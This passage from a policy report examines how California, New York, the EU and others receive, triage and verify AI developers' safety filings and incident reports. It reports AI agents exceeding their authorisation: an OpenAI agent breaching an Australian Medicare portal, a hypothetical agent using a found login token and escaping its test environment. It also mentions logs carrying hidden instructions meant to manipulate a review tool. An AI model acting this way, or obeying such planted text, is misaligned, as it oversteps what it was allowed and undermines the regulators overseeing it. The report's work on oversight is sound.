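Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack, and the investigation could obtain documents that Cal OES cannot demand. Cal OES apparently had no incident report to refer to Bonta, so the investigation does not show that the filing system worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

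The METR and Redwood investigators could not fill the gap completely. OpenAI restricted their work to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. Wiener had an interest in defending SB 1047, particularly while running for Congress, but OpenAI also thought SB 53 was too narrow. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

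### The Midas Project reads OpenAI's public documents

Without access to any confidential filings, the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) sets out the group's argument.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model to one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier would determine which protections the model needed.

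The Midas Project compared that promise with the system cards, or safety reports, for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. None of them included a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that policy does not include an assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and that the newer framework explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

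Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but it is harder to show that this broke the law. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and its reply did not make clear whether it had. If it did, the dispute would depend on whether OpenAI promised in its framework to publish them. The Attorney General could ask for the internal assessments, and a court could impose penalties of up to $3 million if it upheld all three allegations.

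This comparison required one policy and three public reports, so even a small team at Cal OES could probably have made it in a few days. But SB 53 does not require the office to check developers' published frameworks. Watchdogs, journalists and competitors can do that work for the state because the frameworks are public, but they cannot check the summaries of internal-use risk, which are confidential.

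### Late notice in Australia

The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government Medicare data portal in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Bot Mutiny lists the case among incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

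OpenAI informed the European Commission of the Hugging Face hack much faster than it disclosed the Medicare breach. This may be because the EU had a designated recipient, a reporting duty and the prospect of fines within weeks. The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation, because OpenAI may have taken much longer to discover the Medicare breach.

Australia could not rely on agencies in other countries to tell it about the incident. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share confidential information with non-EU countries under special agreements, but it would first have to know about the incident. If an agent enters a government's systems, that government may therefore depend on the developer to tell it or on its own security staff to notice.

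### The cryptography disclosure

The US and British governments were better prepared for a different kind of disclosure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made their discoveries separately. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that they told the US government before the public and withheld the methods.

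The US government then briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, it saw no immediate threat. It could therefore judge the substance of what it had received. Its assessment is much stronger evidence of technical ability than an acknowledgment of receipt or a general follow-up question.

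Both governments had long employed people who study codes and handle secrets. The companies also had little reason to hide the weaknesses they had discovered, since disclosing them did not mean admitting a mistake. The information may also have been easier to verify. A cryptographer can check a mathematical attack from a complete description of the method, whereas an official investigating an escaped agent needs logs and other evidence that the developer controls.

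On 2 December, three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards. The companies' private disclosure probably prompted this warning, since they had told the government before going public and brought forward their own move to the same standards. But the timing alone does not prove the connection, because the move was already under way and the agency could have had other reasons to speed it up. A statement from the agency, or the date it learned of the weaknesses, could settle the question.

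## Proposals and laws to strengthen the recipients, late 2026

By early December 2026, California had passed two laws meant to create a supply of trustworthy outside AI auditors, and New York had opened an office that would start receiving safety filings in January. More ambitious ideas, such as letting California order the shutdown of a dangerous model, were still proposals.

| Measure | Main shortage it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
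|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813: state-approved outside verifiers | Skill | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California's AB 1405: registry of AI auditors | Skill | Law; registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| European capacity to check developers' claims | Skill | Request in an open letter |
| New York's RAISE Act: AI office in the state's financial regulator | Money and organisation | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
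| California's recommendations of 18 November | Legal powers | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act: confidential federal channel for incident reports | Organisation | Bill in Congress |
| Secure platform for sharing reports between states | Time | Proposal by a legal commentator |

### Outside verifiers in California

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It lets the state approve private bodies, called "independent verification organizations", to assess the risks of AI models. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must develop the criteria for choosing them by 1 January 2028. Companies, universities and nonprofits can apply if they show expertise in assessing AI risks.

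AB 1405, signed into law at the same time, covers anyone who audits whether an AI system complies with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029, auditors must register with the same agency before selling such audits. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

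California Governor Newsom says he has ordered agencies to speed up both laws, but neither law helps officials read the filings they have now. Developers also don't have to hire a verifier. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework, and the companies with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to volunteer.

Developers get a small legal benefit from an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Under an early draft described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would instead have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have persuaded more companies to hire verifiers, but also made a carelessly issued certificate more harmful.

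Suppose Larkfield hires a verifier called Northgate, which finds that Larkfield's agents can escape their test environment. Northgate would tell Larkfield, but SB 813 does not require it to tell any official. Its annual reports to the agency and the Legislature need to cover only its methods, its governance and funding, and changes to its application. Cal OES, which receives Larkfield's own risk summaries, might never learn that Northgate's findings contradicted them.

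Earlier drafts would also have created a state commission on AI safety standards. In one version, the commission would have provided technical expertise, assessed risks, and kept formal links with state agencies that use AI. Cal OES could have asked the commission to help interpret a difficult filing. The final law has no commission and leaves the work to the Government Operations Agency.

### Who pays the verifiers and who checks them

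Under SB 813, a company can pay the verifier that assesses it. The fee must be a reasonable market rate and may not depend on the result. Larkfield therefore can't offer its verifier, Northgate, a bonus for a good report, but Northgate may still hope that Larkfield will hire it again next year. The state could weaken this incentive to please Larkfield by choosing the verifier itself and charging Larkfield for the work.

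AB 1405 bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. A 2025 draft would have extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, and would also have barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law replaced the rule on past employers with a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

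Supporters and opponents of AB 1405 disagreed about whether AI auditing is mature enough to regulate. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because the field lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supports AI regulation, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered AI auditors could create similar confidence.

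Bennett's point applies well to frontier models. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against detailed written rules. Without comparable rules, an AI verifier can honestly report that a model passed a test that was far too easy. But standards are unlikely to develop if nobody does the work. SB 813 tries to speed up their development by requiring working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, since competitors have some reason to object to a test designed to suit one of them.

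The agency can suspend a verifier for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor documentation, weak cybersecurity or apparent incompetence. It needs some technical staff of its own to recognise incompetence, though fewer than it would need to test every model.

One cheap check would be to have a second verifier repeat a few tests chosen at random. If a report contains *n* results, *k* of them are wrong and the agency repeats *m*, its chance of finding at least one error is

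1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four wrong results out of 20, repeating three tests would catch an error 51% of the time, and repeating five would catch one 72% of the time. If only one result were wrong, repeating three tests would catch it just 15% of the time. And no number of repeated tests would reveal that Northgate had left out an important one. Someone at the agency has to know which tests should be there.

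*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, describes stricter terms that Anthropic has proposed for outside evaluation. Developers of advanced models would have to hire an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review that identifies any key claims it disagrees with.

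Under those terms, an official at Cal OES could read the review and learn where a specialist thought Larkfield's report was wrong. Anthropic has an interest in how the rules are designed, and the developer would still hire its own evaluator under Anthropic's plan. But mandatory publication would make a favourable review of a bad report more embarrassing for the evaluator.

### Checking developers' claims in Europe

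European campaigners want the government to do more of the checking itself. In the open letter that Uuk describes, the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA pointed out that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act depend on developers' own declarations. They asked for government capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about computing use and test results.

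Computing use is the easier of the two to check. Suppose Larkfield tells the EU AI Office that it trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the level at which the EU presumes that a model belongs in its highest-risk category. The office learns that the training took 30 days on a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^19 operations a second. At full speed, the cluster could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, so by Larkfield's figure it ran at only 19% of its maximum. At 40%, the rate assumed earlier for the US reporting thresholds, the model would have exceeded the EU's level. Something innocent, such as a long hardware failure, may explain the difference, but the office now has a reason to ask for the cluster's logs.

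One engineer would need a few days to make that comparison. A team of specialists could need several months to verify a claim that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Office hopes to add about 40 posts in 2027, and its managers could use some of them for computing checks without greatly reducing the office's capacity to test models.

The letter also asks EU leaders to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, an idea from Canada. A shared board could help smaller countries that cannot employ their own specialists, but governments would have to agree on which confidential documents it could see.

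### Triage when specialists are scarce

An agency with only one or two specialists has to decide which filings to read first. In their November 2026 guide to implementing laws like SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in bad policies and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Good triage helps by getting the most informative incidents to someone who can learn from them.

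They advise California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models. Following the first piece of advice would make triage harder, because there would be more information to sort.

A simple system could start with three questions that require little expertise. Is the incident still going on? Did the model do something nobody had instructed or authorised it to do? Do people outside the company use the same model? A duty officer could send any report with at least one "yes" to a specialist the same day. Larkfield's original report, in which an agent used a login token it had found, would reach the specialist because of the second question, even though the incident was over and nobody was hurt.

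The answers still depend on what the developer writes. If Larkfield writes that its agent "followed its instructions", an officer without technical knowledge will probably answer "no" to the second question. The agency could guard against this by sending the specialist a small random sample of the reports it ranked as routine.

### New York's new office

New York has given the job to an AI office within its Department of Financial Services, the regulator of the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets the office make rules.

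The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that it had its first full-time employee by September. Marc Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. That experience is useful for setting up a regulator, but the office will need other people to interpret an agent's logs.

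DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January. The statute published by the New York State Senate requires privately held companies to list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. Each company must also name a main contact and backups, so DIGIT should know whom to call about an incident report.

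New York's office will have several advantages over Cal OES.

| | Cal OES | New York's DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Advice on changing the law | SB 53 does not ask for any | Must recommend changes |
| Dedicated source of money | None in SB 53 | Charges on large developers |
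| Enforcement | Attorney General | DIGIT for some provisions, Attorney General for others |

Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that DIGIT has its own enforcement role. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit and DIGIT will need a procedure for sharing cases, or New York could have the same gap as California between reading disclosures and enforcing the law.

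The 72-hour deadline gives DIGIT a better chance to warn other possible victims, but the reports will contain less information. After three days, Larkfield may not know how its agent got out. DIGIT will have to follow up on more reports, and the deadline will help only if DIGIT has the staff to do so.

DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to improve what it receives, perhaps by asking for the model's name or whether an incident is continuing. It would still depend on what the law makes reportable. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states define catastrophic risk the same way, so New York could have a similar argument about whether an event like the Hugging Face hack counts.

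### Developer fees or general budgets

Large developers will share DIGIT's cost of administering their disclosures. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the charge as a "pro rata assessment".

By the earlier estimate, it would take 13 specialists to review five filings a month in depth. At $250,000 each, they would cost $3.25 million a year. If ten developers split that equally, each would pay $325,000. This is about 0.07% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers.

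The main advantage of such a fee is that DIGIT will compete less with other public services for money than Cal OES does. It also puts the cost on the companies that create the work, not taxpayers.

Fees also have weaknesses. Companies that pay for an office will watch its spending closely and may complain that thorough reviews are expensive. Money from the general budget makes it easier to hire staff before fees come in. Fees from California's auditor registry will go into a special fund, but the agency can spend them only after the Legislature approves. Legislators could therefore leave the registry short of staff even if auditors had paid enough to cover the positions.

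Each auditor's fee would also depend on how many auditors share the cost. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could drive out universities and small nonprofits.

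Critics can also use that estimate to make a good argument about cost. The lower figure is eight times what Cal OES requested for handling filings under SB 53, and could pay for 20 specialists at $250,000 each. Supporters can reply that the registry will cover many kinds of AI audit, and that the state might not find 20 specialists willing to work for it. But even five would probably do more for Cal OES in 2027 than a registry that opens in 2029.

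### The powers California wants

On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for much stronger powers. The Legislature would have to pass them, and because Newsom's term ends in January 2027, his successor would decide whether to sign the resulting bills. Each power would require officials to make a different kind of judgement.

| Proposed power | What officials would have to judge | Staff they would need |
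|---|---|---|
| Set baseline safety standards for all AI companies | Which tests and safeguards are good enough | Specialists in each main danger, who can update the standards as models change |
| Require wider incident reporting | Which of many more reports are urgent | Duty officers to sort them and specialists to read the important ones |
| Order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Whether a model is dangerous enough to stop, perhaps within hours | A specialist and a lawyer on call, and a senior official who can give the order |
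| Cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI | How much of a company's research its models do without people | Engineers who can interpret research records and computing logs |

The recommendations would also require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. This would fix the biggest weakness of SB 813, but it would need many testers. If ten developers each released three major models a year and a verifier tested each model at three stages, there would be 90 evaluations a year. At 2,400 hours each, the earlier estimate for the EU, they would occupy 150 full-time specialists. Lighter tests during training would reduce the number of specialists needed, but the state would have to decide which stages can safely have lighter tests.

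The shutdown power depends on good judgement more than on the number of staff. Let *p* be the chance that a model will cause a disaster if it keeps running, *H* the harm from the disaster and *S* the harm from shutting the model down. If a shutdown would prevent the disaster, the state should order one when

*p* > *S* / *H*

If a shutdown would cost hospitals, businesses and other users $50 million, and the disaster would cost $5 billion, officials should act when the chance of disaster is above 1%. An emergency manager could help estimate both costs. But only someone who understands the model could tell whether the chance is closer to 0.1%, which would not justify a shutdown, or 10%, which would.

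Companies would also have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. This requirement calls for less judgement in a crisis, because officials can arrange and time a drill in advance. Hochul said New York may look into a similar safeguard, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a federal bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems. A developer's shutdown controls would not stop a copy of the model that a thief had already moved to another computer.

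The cap on self-improving AI would be the hardest to enforce. The Governor's office describes the danger as a model that designs its own successor without human input. In practice, an engineer may only glance at each of a hundred changes a model suggested before approving them. Officials would have to decide whether that counts as human input, and a company could easily keep a person in the process for show. An inspector could compare the time engineers spent reviewing changes with the amount of code they approved, but would need access to the company's internal records.

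### One federal office or many state offices

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds much the same priorities in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would hurt American innovation.

The existing laws conflict less than that suggests. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster. DIGIT can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative to its own reporting requirements, much as Cal OES can. Larkfield's lawyers would still need to track two deadlines and two portals, but they could send nearly the same document to both.

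The duplication is more serious for the governments, because several states may compete for the same few specialists and each could end up with one or two people and nobody to check their work. A single well-staffed federal office would avoid this.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main state laws, override them, and strengthen the federal center that tests AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also override parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, affecting their rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would also create a confidential federal channel for developers and the public to report incidents.

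The post criticises the bill for leaving out whistleblower protections, which another federal proposal had included. Without them, a federal office that receives developers' reports would have fewer ways to notice a misleading one, because an engineer's warning may be the only sign that a company's account is incomplete.

If Congress cancelled the state duties before a federal office was ready, no one would receive legally required incident reports. Congress could avoid that by keeping the state duties in force until the federal office had hired its specialists. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

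### Making each hour of reading count

Common templates can save officials time with few drawbacks. New York and California already ask for the same four items in an incident report, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* and the California statute on Counsel Stack, so an analyst in one state can compare a report with one from the other. But the states have also copied omissions, such as the date the company discovered the incident. A better template could add that date, the model's name and links to earlier filings about it. A standard layout also makes stolen filings easier to search, but this risk is minor if the agency protects them well.

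States could save much more by sharing the work of reading disclosures. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for sharing the reports. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of a financial regulator.

Suppose three states receive the same five filings every month, and each state wants to spend 300 hours reviewing each filing. Working separately, they would need about 38 specialists in total. If one state reviewed each filing and the other two spent five hours checking its conclusions, they would need 13. They could rotate the work so that no state always depended on another's judgement.

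California might not be able to take part fully. Cal OES can send an incident report to an "appropriate state agency", but that may mean only a Californian one, and the sharing clause omits internal-use summaries. New York might therefore be able to send its reports to California without getting California's in return.

Every additional office with a copy is also another target for thieves. If each of five offices independently had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10%. The usual answer is a shared platform that keeps one copy, lets officials read it there, and records who opened it. That reduces the number of places to attack, but a successful thief would get everything. The most sensitive attachments, such as details of how a company protects its model weights, should probably stay with the state that asked for them or on the company's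 own computers.

Narrower reporting duties would save time and put fewer secrets in government files. They make the most sense for routine documents. For example, a company could file a full risk summary once a year and report only important changes in the other quarters. Narrowing the duty to report incidents makes less sense, because frontier developers file so few incident reports that officials would save little time, and California's narrow definition had already excluded the Hugging Face hack.

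AI tools could help most with the longest documents. An agent that runs for six hours can produce far more log entries than a person can read, and a language model could find where the agent first looked for a password. It could also detect that Larkfield's July summary contradicted its September report. Investigators use software to search FinCEN's bank reports, but finding a name is much easier than judging why an agent did something.

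Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because many of the best models belong to the companies that send the filings. If Cal OES gave Larkfield's report to a competitor's chatbot, Larkfield would reasonably object. If Cal OES used Larkfield's own model, the model might assess the report too leniently. An agency could instead run a model with downloadable weights offline on its own computers.

The agency would also have to protect the tool from manipulation, since a log could contain hidden instructions for the model to ignore part of it. A specialist could regularly read a random sample of filings without the tool to find out what it misses. DIGIT could test a tool this way on invented reports before the first real ones arrive in January.

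### Hiring from the industry

Agencies need people who have worked with frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the companies they would be judging. Critics worry that such officials will trust their former colleagues too much or go easy on a company that might hire them later.

People often change employers in this small field, as the author list of the November guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues shows. One member of the writing group is now at Cal OES and another is at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. There is no sign that these moves affected the advice. But a company that hires someone who helped design a reporting system gets an employee who knows how officials are likely to read its reports.

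A ban on hiring from the industry would have the same drawback as a strict EU ban on evaluators with industry ties. Limited restrictions would reduce that drawback. An official could stay out of cases about a former employer for a year or two, and wait a similar time before joining a company whose filings they had reviewed. The waiting period would put off some applicants, especially if the state pays far less than developers do, so the agency might have to pay officials during it.

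Capture can also happen without a job offer. An analyst who speaks to the same three engineers at Larkfield every month may come to see the company's problems from their point of view. Rotating analysts between companies would help, but an office with two specialists has little room to do so. A second opinion from another state would be easier to arrange, if the law lets the two offices discuss the same filing.
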